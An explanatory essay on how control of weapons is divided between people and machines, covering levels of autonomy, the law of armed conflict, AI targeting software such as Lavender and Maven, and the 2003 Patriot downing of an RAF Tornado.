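# Sharing control of weapons between people and machines: how humanitarian and military considerations are balanced

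## Shared control and the considerations it must balance

A shared control policy is a rule that divides the decisions in an attack between people and machines and sets when control passes from one to the other. Armed forces have used such rules for decades, mostly for guns and missiles that defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming fire. The rules became an international issue in 2014, when states began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and some other weapons. In 2019 the states in those talks agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, but they did not specify what a person must do, or at what point in an attack, for that responsibility to be real.

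Military and humanitarian considerations both affect how people and machines should share control, and they often conflict. A commander who fears a fast missile or a jammed radio has reason to let the machine do more, but the risk to people near the target is a reason to keep a person involved for longer.

### The course of an attack

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a mobile radar that guides an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. The radar is in farmland a few kilometres from a village. The air force has a munition that can circle over an area, home in on radar signals and dive.

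During planning, the first stage, staff officers decide that a particular type of radar is worth attacking, mark out the area where the munition may fly, set a time limit and estimate who else is in that area. Software may help them, but people still make nearly all the choices, and a weapon that later acts alone does so within the limits they set.

Then an operator activates the weapon. If the operator has already picked out a particular radar, activation determines what the munition will hit. Otherwise, the operator has chosen only a type of target and an area to search. A person watching a video feed can do the searching, or a sensor can do it by comparing incoming signals with a stored pattern.

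Suppose a search finds two radars of the right type, one in a field and one beside a village school. A person may select the target, confirm a selection made by software, or learn of the selection only after the strike. Firing is a separate matter, since a person can leave the search to the machine but keep the decision to fire, or choose the target and leave the final steering to the munition.

The last factor is the point after which nobody can stop the attack. For an artillery shell, that point is the moment of firing. An operator with a working radio link may be able to call off a circling munition until seconds before impact, but if the link has failed, the last chance to stop it has passed without anyone noticing. Saying that "a human is in control" of such an attack is therefore not very informative, because the same operator can have full control over the plan and none over whether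 the weapon strikes the field or the school.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely used one rests on two of these stages, selecting a target and attacking it, which are known in the debate as the critical functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, details its legal position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when a measurement such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal matches a generalised "target profile". The user knows what kind of thing the weapon will strike and roughly where it will search, but not which object it will strike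 or exactly when.

This definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how sophisticated it is. Landmines, some loitering munitions (weapons that circle while they search) and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship all qualify, and none of them needs artificial intelligence. A drone that only navigates by itself does not qualify, nor does a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, but it belongs in any account of shared control because it shapes what an officer sees.

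United States policy uses nearly the same definition, but British military doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. No existing weapon met that standard, and a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from everyone else's.

The functional definition also has a drawback, because it puts a gun that shoots down rockets in the same class as a munition that searches for targets over a town. Deciding whether a weapon is objectionable therefore requires knowing how people and the machine divide the work, not only that the weapon is autonomous.

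### Five levels of control

The most convenient scale for this comes from research on how people supervise machinery. The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted that research to weapons in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* and distinguished five levels. Later scholars reworded the levels slightly, and their version follows, with clearing photographs from a phone as an everyday comparison.

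| Level | Who does what | Clearing photographs from a phone | A weapon | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The owner picks a photograph and deletes it | A gunner sights a tank and fires | In the loop |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | The phone lists blurred pictures and the owner ticks some | An officer chooses from a list that software compiled from surveillance data | In the loop |
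| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | The phone marks a picture and waits for a "yes" | A sentry gun detects an intruder and waits for the command post | In the loop |
| L4 | The machine selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it | The phone deletes pictures while the owner looks on with a finger near "cancel" | A ship's gun fires on incoming missiles while the crew supervises | On the loop |
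| L5 | The machine selects and attacks with no one involved after activation | The phone deletes pictures overnight under a setting the owner chose months ago | A landmine | Out of the loop |

The largest step on the scale is the one from L3 to L4, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. At L3 an operator who is distracted, or dead, or out of radio contact prevents the attack. At L4 the same operator lets it happen. (Specialists in human-machine interaction also use "out of the loop" in another sense, for a supervisor who has lost track of what the system is doing. That can happen at L4, with the person still sitting at the console.)

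Sharkey regards L1 as the ideal and would accept L2 if the operator has the time and attention to deliberate about each target. He rejects the rest. He objects to L3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and to L4 because an attack that goes ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. His objection to L4 depends partly on his wording, which gives the person "restricted time to veto". The later version requires only a supervisor with the power to override, so it covers operators with two seconds to intervene as well as those with two minutes, and it is hard to see how one judgement could fit both.

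A weapon can also change levels. A drone that needs approval for each strike operates at L3 while its radio link works. If the link drops, the drone must either abandon the attack or continue at L5, and somebody must decide in advance which it will do. A shared control policy therefore has to cover the handover as well as the initial division of labour.

The scale also leaves out many of the ways to keep a weapon under control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, treats supervision as only one kind of control. Commanders can also restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets, area and running time, and control its surroundings, by keeping civilians out or using it only where there are none. The scale puts both a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea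 for one minute and a mine that lies in a field for ten years at L5, despite their very different running times and surroundings.

### What the law requires of an attacker

The main legal rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52), attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

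Those last words matter a great deal for autonomous weapons because a target's status can change. A tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one, but a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned is one only while it is carrying soldiers to the front. People's status can change even faster, since a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one can look much alike to a sensor.

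Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and Boulanin and colleagues argue that no number can fix the relation between them. Both also change with the time and place of the strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not know. The ICRC accepts that an air force sending several munitions against radars in a single assault on an air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault. But if a munition searches for any target it can find, each of its strikes must be proportionate on its own.

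The rule on precautions (Article 57) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. This duty to cancel corresponds to the last stage of the radar attack. Whatever attackers learn after launch, they can perform the duty only if someone can recall the munition.

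Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible", but the CCW protocols do. Article 3(10) of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), a revision of the CCW's 1980 mines protocol, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in light of "all circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations". The 1980 protocol (Article 3(4)) and the protocol on incendiary weapons (Article 1(5)) contain the same definition. The 1996 text also lists some of these circumstances, without ranking them: the effect of the mines on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, possible protective measures such as fences and warning signs, the availability of alternatives, and the military requirements for the minefield.

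The ICRC holds that a weapon's speed does not lower the standard, even when it makes human checking infeasible. In its view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed, and the rules may oblige the attacker to use that other weapon. This seems the better reading of a rule that expressly covers the choice of weapons. If it is right, feasibility applies to the commander's initial choice of how much control to keep, as well as to what the operator can do afterwards.

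What the person must judge also depends on when an attack begins. Some lawyers hold that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Both the ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On that view, the person who switches the weapon on must judge at that moment every strike it might make for as long as it runs. This is manageable for a short search over open water but may well be impossible over a town.

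These questions stem from a disagreement about what the law regulates. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two readings. On the first, the law regulates only effects, so armies may use any mixture of people and machines that keeps the results lawful, and good enough sensors could one day justify L5 almost anywhere. On the second, which the ICRC holds, the law also requires human beings to make the evaluations, so no sensor could ever replace them. The disagreement has so far mattered less in practice than one might expect, because experts from both camps at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm accepted limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and some form of human supervision or intervention as the minimum.

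### Reasons to delegate and reasons to keep control

The oldest military reason for delegating control to machines is reaction time. A missile approaching a ship may leave the crew too little time to detect it, identify it and fire. Another reason is that radio links can be lost. An enemy who jams the signal can disable any weapon that needs a human command, but an autonomous weapon keeps working. Delegation also reduces the number of operators needed. If every munition needs one person's attention from launch to impact, a force that launches three hundred at once needs three hundred operators. Finally, a machine that searches alone can keep soldiers out of danger, which, as Boulanin and colleagues note, commanders may regard as an ethical duty.

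Each of these reasons supports less than people sometimes claim. Reaction time is a good argument for automatic fire against incoming missiles, but it is irrelevant to a strike that a staff has planned for a week. Jamming is a stronger reason to let a munition finish an attack that a person has already chosen than to let the munition choose what to attack. Using fewer operators also adds a risk, because people who supervise several systems at once are more likely to trust them without checking.

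The most immediate humanitarian concern is harm to civilians. Sensors measure physical features, but the facts that protect a person are often not physical. For example, whether someone is stealing rifles from a barracks to sell them or to arm the enemy makes a legal difference that a camera cannot detect. Early in the debate, the roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposing argument that machines feel no fear or anger, can risk holding their fire, and might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He still thought the technical problems were daunting, above all telling targets apart. His argument is a reason to keep testing the machines, but it does not show that removing the person would help, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes and each can catch some of the other's.

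Responsibility is a separate concern. A court normally has to find intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. If a munition strikes an ambulance because of an unusual sensor error, the commander can argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and the programmer can say that somebody else chose to launch. Both may be telling the truth, in which case no one is held responsible for the deaths.

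The dignity objection concerns the people the weapon is meant to hit, including enemy soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, told a CCW meeting in 2016 that autonomous weapons turn human targets into "zeros and ones". On this view, a human should decide whether a particular person dies, and should be able to show mercy even where the law does not require it.

Humanitarian and military considerations largely overlap. A munition that hits a decoy is wasted, and one that hits a school bus instead of a radar kills children and leaves the radar working. Commanders also worry that a weapon could misidentify their own troops as the enemy. Boulanin and colleagues found that armed forces want predictable weapons and human supervision for safety and efficiency, apart from any legal requirement.

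Humanitarian and military considerations begin to conflict when human review has military disadvantages. An extra minute of review may save a family in the village, but it may also give the radar time to guide a missile into an aircraft. Respecting human dignity brings no military benefit. Heyns's objection, which rests on dignity, would still apply to a weapon that only ever hit enemy soldiers, even though that weapon would satisfy its commander and spare every civilian.

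### Limits and weights

When military and humanitarian considerations conflict, a policy can treat the humanitarian ones as limits, which no gain justifies crossing, or as weights, which count against an action but give way to a large enough gain. Let *A* be the military advantage of an attack, *H* the civilian harm, and *k* how heavily that harm counts. A policy that uses only weights allows the attack whenever *A* is greater than *kH*. A limit rules out certain attacks before anyone has worked out *A*.

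Distinction is a limit in this sense, because no advantage, however great, permits an attack on civilians as such. Proportionality involves weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but it is still a prohibition, since an attack becomes unlawful once the harm is excessive. The law does not set a value for *k*. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war presents the rules in the same order: attacks must be directed only at lawful targets, must not cause excessive harm even when the target is lawful, and must be carried out with all feasible precautions.

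Article 3 of the mines protocol contains all three. Article 3(7) forbids anyone to direct mines against civilians "in all circumstances", Article 3(8) forbids placing them where the expected harm would be excessive, and Article 3(10) asks for feasible precautions. The ban on targeting civilians has no exception for feasibility, but a duty in Article 5 does. An army that uses certain long-lived anti-personnel mines must fence and monitor the area, unless enemy action forces the army out and makes compliance impossible.

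In practice, though, the line between a fixed limit and a consideration to be weighed is less clear than on paper. The principle of distinction forbids aiming at civilians, but an attacker has to verify the target only as far as is feasible, which depends partly on military considerations. The need for speed can never justify firing on a vehicle that the operator knows to be a school bus, but it can affect how long the operator must look before deciding what the vehicle is. This is perhaps the most important gap in the law for shared control, because a policy can fully respect the ban on aiming at civilians and still leave operators so little time to look that the ban protects few people.

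Some lawyers would say that the whole law of armed conflict is a balance. Michael Schmitt, in an essay for the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, describes military necessity and humanity as balanced both when states develop the rules and when soldiers apply them, and he warns that a drift towards humanitarian considerations could upset that balance. This is a persuasive account of how states make law, but it does not follow that a commander may weigh the two again in every attack. States already weighed them when they wrote the rule of distinction, and the commander's task is to apply the result.

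States can also change their minds about which kind of rule they want. They first allowed anti-personnel mines under conditions, such as fences, warning signs and self-destruct timers, and let armies take military requirements into account. Civilians kept stepping on the mines, and in 1997 a large majority of states agreed to a treaty banning them outright. An army bound by the treaty can no longer use military requirements to justify laying one.

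## Approving targets that software recommends

Some military targeting software sorts intelligence and recommends people or buildings as targets, but leaves the attack to others. An officer either chooses among the recommended targets (L2) or approves or rejects each one (L3). At both levels, the protection of civilians depends in practice on the officer's check, and the law does not specify how long that check must last or what the officer must examine.

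### From surveillance data to a list of names

The best-known example is Lavender, which Israeli military intelligence used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The investigation is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used such systems during the war.

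By their account, the military gave the software data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book on building such a machine, by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of suspicious characteristics: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

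Somebody has to decide how high a person's rating must be before that person is nominated as a target. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets. At the peak, the system marked 37,000 people. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less than those already on the list, so a larger share of the additions are probably mistakes. Whoever changes the threshold may therefore affect more lives than anyone who reviews individual files.

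The choice of training examples also affects whom the software picks out. A source who worked with the data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned to treat these workers' communication patterns as suspicious.

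One of the programs used for the later steps, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. A separate system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), recommended buildings as targets.

### What the officers reported and what the military disputes

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found that 90 per cent of the people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

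This check could not detect most of the errors that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, the officer checking the target would hear a male voice and miss the error.

The army also decided in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept. Two officers said that it permitted 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants fell to five after the first week, which made attacks on family homes difficult, and then rose again. An army that applies a standard limit to every junior militant does not make the comparison that proportionality requires, because it sets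 the acceptable harm before anyone considers what killing a particular man would achieve.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes nearly all of this. In a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people cleared for attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, that commanders assess civilian harm strike by strike, and that most of its munitions are precision-guided. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer statement (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026), it says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

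The two sides are largely describing different things. The military mostly cites what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of intense bombing. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also found the accounts partly compatible. It said the open question is whether anyone properly vets a nomination after the software's initial assessment.

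The military's account and the officers' conflict on one point, whether software rates how likely people are to be militants. The military told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He added that people still make the decisions. His lecture makes the officers' account of the ratings seem better supported than the military's.

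The review times and the civilian allowances rest on testimony alone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess such claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. It is also uncertain how long the practice of 20-second checks lasted, because the accounts are hard to reconcile. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, but others said that Lavender's lists received blanket approval about two weeks into the war and expanded to tens of thousands of names later still.

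The same software could operate at L2 or L3, depending on how people use it. Lavender belongs at L2 if the military is right that analysts used it as a search tool and reached their own conclusions, but it operated at L3 if the officers are right that people approved its recommendations with almost no scrutiny.

### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

If software nominates 1,000 targets, one officer who spends 20 seconds on each can review them all in about 5.6 hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 167 hours, or one day for fourteen officers on twelve-hour shifts.

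Suppose that a tenth of the nominations are wrong, the error rate the officers reported, and that reviewers never reject a correct one. The catch rates below are assumptions.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes that remain | All strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20 per cent | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 80 per cent | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

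In this example, better review spares 60 wrongly identified people and whoever is near them, but it does not protect the people near the 900 correct targets. If the rules allow up to 15 bystander deaths per strike, they would tolerate up to 13,500 in those 900 strikes. Although this figure is a maximum rather than a forecast, it shows that a generous allowance can matter far more than the software's error rate.

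One of the officers defended the short checks by saying that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant. This argument is less convincing given that fifty officers on twelve-hour shifts could give ten minutes to each of the 37,000 people on the list in a little over ten days. Ten minutes may well be too short to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, and the army's earlier procedure for senior commanders took much longer. But time was short because of how many reviewers the army used and how fast it wanted to bomb, and it could change both. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile cannot choose to take longer. The ICRC's view that speed does not lower the standard of precaution is easiest to accept when the attacker has chosen the speed.

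### Why reviewers agree with the machine

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to question the recommendation. Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not point it out.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually but not always right, and others had none. Those with the aid missed events that it did not announce, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The people without an aid did better on the monitoring task.

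Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later studied the question in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from software or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were biased in its favour, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers worse by giving them confidence in the software before they understand how it fails. However, the participants were members of the public and were under no pressure to produce more targets.

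B. described that pressure as part of the job. "They really shouted at us," he said of the demand for targets. Such pressure gives an officer a reason to approve targets that is unrelated to trust in the machine, and an experiment that tests only trust would not detect it.

### How much the reviewer decides

Agreeing with a machine is not always a bias. If the machine is nearly always right, a sensible reviewer will nearly always agree, and the question is then how much the reviewer contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. For a weapon that classifies objects and an operator who has the final word, their formula is

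Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome (attack or no attack) and *Y* is the machine's classification. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, meaning its uncertainty in bits, which is one for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. The person's share is zero if the classification always predicts the outcome, and 100 per cent if it does not help to predict it at all.

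Suppose software labels 500 of 1,000 vehicles as targets and 500 as harmless, and the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the labels in each group. Half the vehicles are attacked, so *H*(*Z*), the uncertainty about whether a given vehicle is attacked, is 1 bit. Once the label is known, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reviewer's share of control is about 47 per cent. If the reviewer accepts 99 per cent of the labels, that share falls to about 8 per cent.

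A high ResQu score is not evidence that civilians are safer, because the score measures a reviewer's influence, not diligence. A reviewer who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each vehicle would score 100 per cent, while one who studied every file carefully and found the software right would score close to zero.

Douer and Meyer modelled an operator and a machine that each distinguish targets from look-alikes using different evidence. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, the operator's share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is between 40 and 60 per cent, and when they are equally poor, it is between 60 and 80 per cent. The modelled operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate the machine is, so laziness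 and bias do not explain the low figures.

These results depend mainly on the ratio between the two, so a mediocre machine can determine the outcome as thoroughly as an excellent one if the reviewer knows little enough. An officer who has heard a voice for 20 seconds has learned the speaker's sex but hardly anything about whether he is a militant, so the decision on that point rests on the software alone, however accurate it is.

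In the model, even with a machine three times as good, the operator's share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if the operator's and the machine's standards for attacking differ by a factor of more than ten. A reviewer who cares far more about sparing civilians than the designers did will overrule the software more often, and so keeps real influence. An army can encourage this by telling reviewers to apply a stricter standard than the software's. The officers who used Lavender, by contrast, said they had to treat its output more or less as an order.

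Douer and Meyer conclude that the demand to keep a human in the loop can mislead and may leave operators with the blame for outcomes they barely influenced. This is a fair warning about the demand in its simplest form. But they leave time out of their model and assume that the operator always acts, so the model gives L3 and L4 the same score even though inaction has opposite effects at the two levels. They also claim that future weapons will almost certainly outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, but this is a forecast that does not follow from the model.

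### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because analysts could not keep up with drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, plans attacks on detected threats and offers the commander several options. Users could also ask it questions in ordinary language through Claude, a model made by Anthropic, though that arrangement was breaking down by April 2026. Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use the model for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens.

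Maven was central to the American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, on land that had once been part of a military compound. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that many small failures led to the strike, including old intelligence, a shortened schedule for finalizing targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on artificial intelligence (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released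 the investigation's report in September.

The intelligence was out of date because of human failure. Satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, one analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

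The later stages should have caught the error. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Staff in earlier wars spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but much of that work took minutes with Maven. Nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm looked at the site. These details come from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials, so the Indian outlets' reports do not confirm them independently.

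If the officials are right, the staff showed the second form of automation bias, assuming that the record was sound because the software gave no warning. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, maintains that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Both statements may be correct, in which case Palantir and the military each left it to the other to check the record.

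Minab also shows that the calculation about review times leaves out the quality of the reviewer's information. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on the same database entry would still have missed the mistake, whereas a recent photograph would have revealed the playground in seconds. For errors of this kind, an independent source of information matters more than extra time, as the ResQu model also implies.

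UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Their finding is not binding, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September.

### When pace is the goal

Militaries want such software partly because modern surveillance collects more than analysts can read. The commander of Unit 8200 wrote in his book that no number of people could produce enough targets during a war. A system that connects scattered facts might also spare civilians. The IDF says its tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error, and in a statement carried by the NZ Herald it claimed they had reduced civilian harm. B. made a different argument, similar to Ronald Arkin's point about machines and anger, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

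A more accurate system can lead to more civilian deaths if the military uses it to attack more often. For example, if software halves the share of wrong strikes from 10 to 5 per cent but lets an air force carry out 3,000 strikes in the time it once needed for 1,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from 100 to 150. A critic in the NZ Herald's report described a similar combination in Gaza of faster targeting and greater tolerance for civilian deaths. RUSI's commentary concludes that the Israeli military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

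Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so a rise in civilian harm after its introduction does not show that Maven was the cause. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The only survivor said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, so software that is much better at detecting vehicles leaves people with more occupants to identify.

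Even the military gain is less certain than it looks from the number of strikes. Nearly nine months after the war with Iran began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the military advantage used to justify a shorter review may be smaller than commanders assume.

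Approval can still protect civilians under these conditions, but only if the number of strikes depends on how many targets people can properly check. In Minab, and in the officers' account of Gaza, people cut back their checks to keep up with the pace that leaders wanted. Software can help reverse this. After the strike on the school, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies.

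Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, the fault lay with human rules, not malfunctioning machines. He is right that people set the thresholds, the allowances and the pace, but the software removed a limit on how much damage a permissive rule could do. When officers had to build each case by hand, the list of people whom the army would bomb in their homes ran to a few dozen senior commanders.

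## Stopping an automatic air defence: the Patriot in 2003

Armed forces accept supervised autonomy (L4) most readily in air and missile defence, where the system detects an object, classifies it and fires unless an operator intervenes. This is because a crew under missile attack must respond before the missile arrives, whereas an air force planning its strikes can make more time for review by adding reviewers or attacking fewer targets.

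### Seventeen seconds

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 5,000 / 300 seconds, or just under 17. If the ship must destroy it at least 1 kilometre out to avoid the debris, the crew has about 13 seconds. If the radar takes three seconds to establish a track and the shells take one to reach the target, about nine seconds are left for a decision. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can handle one missile, but not two that arrive together.

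By the same calculation, a radar that detects the missile at 50 kilometres gives the crew nearly three minutes, and the argument for automatic fire no longer holds. A system's need for L4 therefore varies with the distance, speed and number of the incoming missiles.

### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it (L3), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (L4).

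The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a missed warhead. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind, and early studies found its software too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It then upgraded the system to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to direct each step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds.

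The Army was very pleased with the system after that war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would end badly. He is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, but two official inquiries into what happened in 2003 support much of his diagnosis.

### The Tornado

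Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

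The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

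The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the crew complied with them. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, describes a similar finding by US Central Command, which attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British account is more useful because it also explains why a silent transponder was enough to cause two deaths.

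Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, because the board thought the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The trade publication FlightGlobal reports that the Patriot crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

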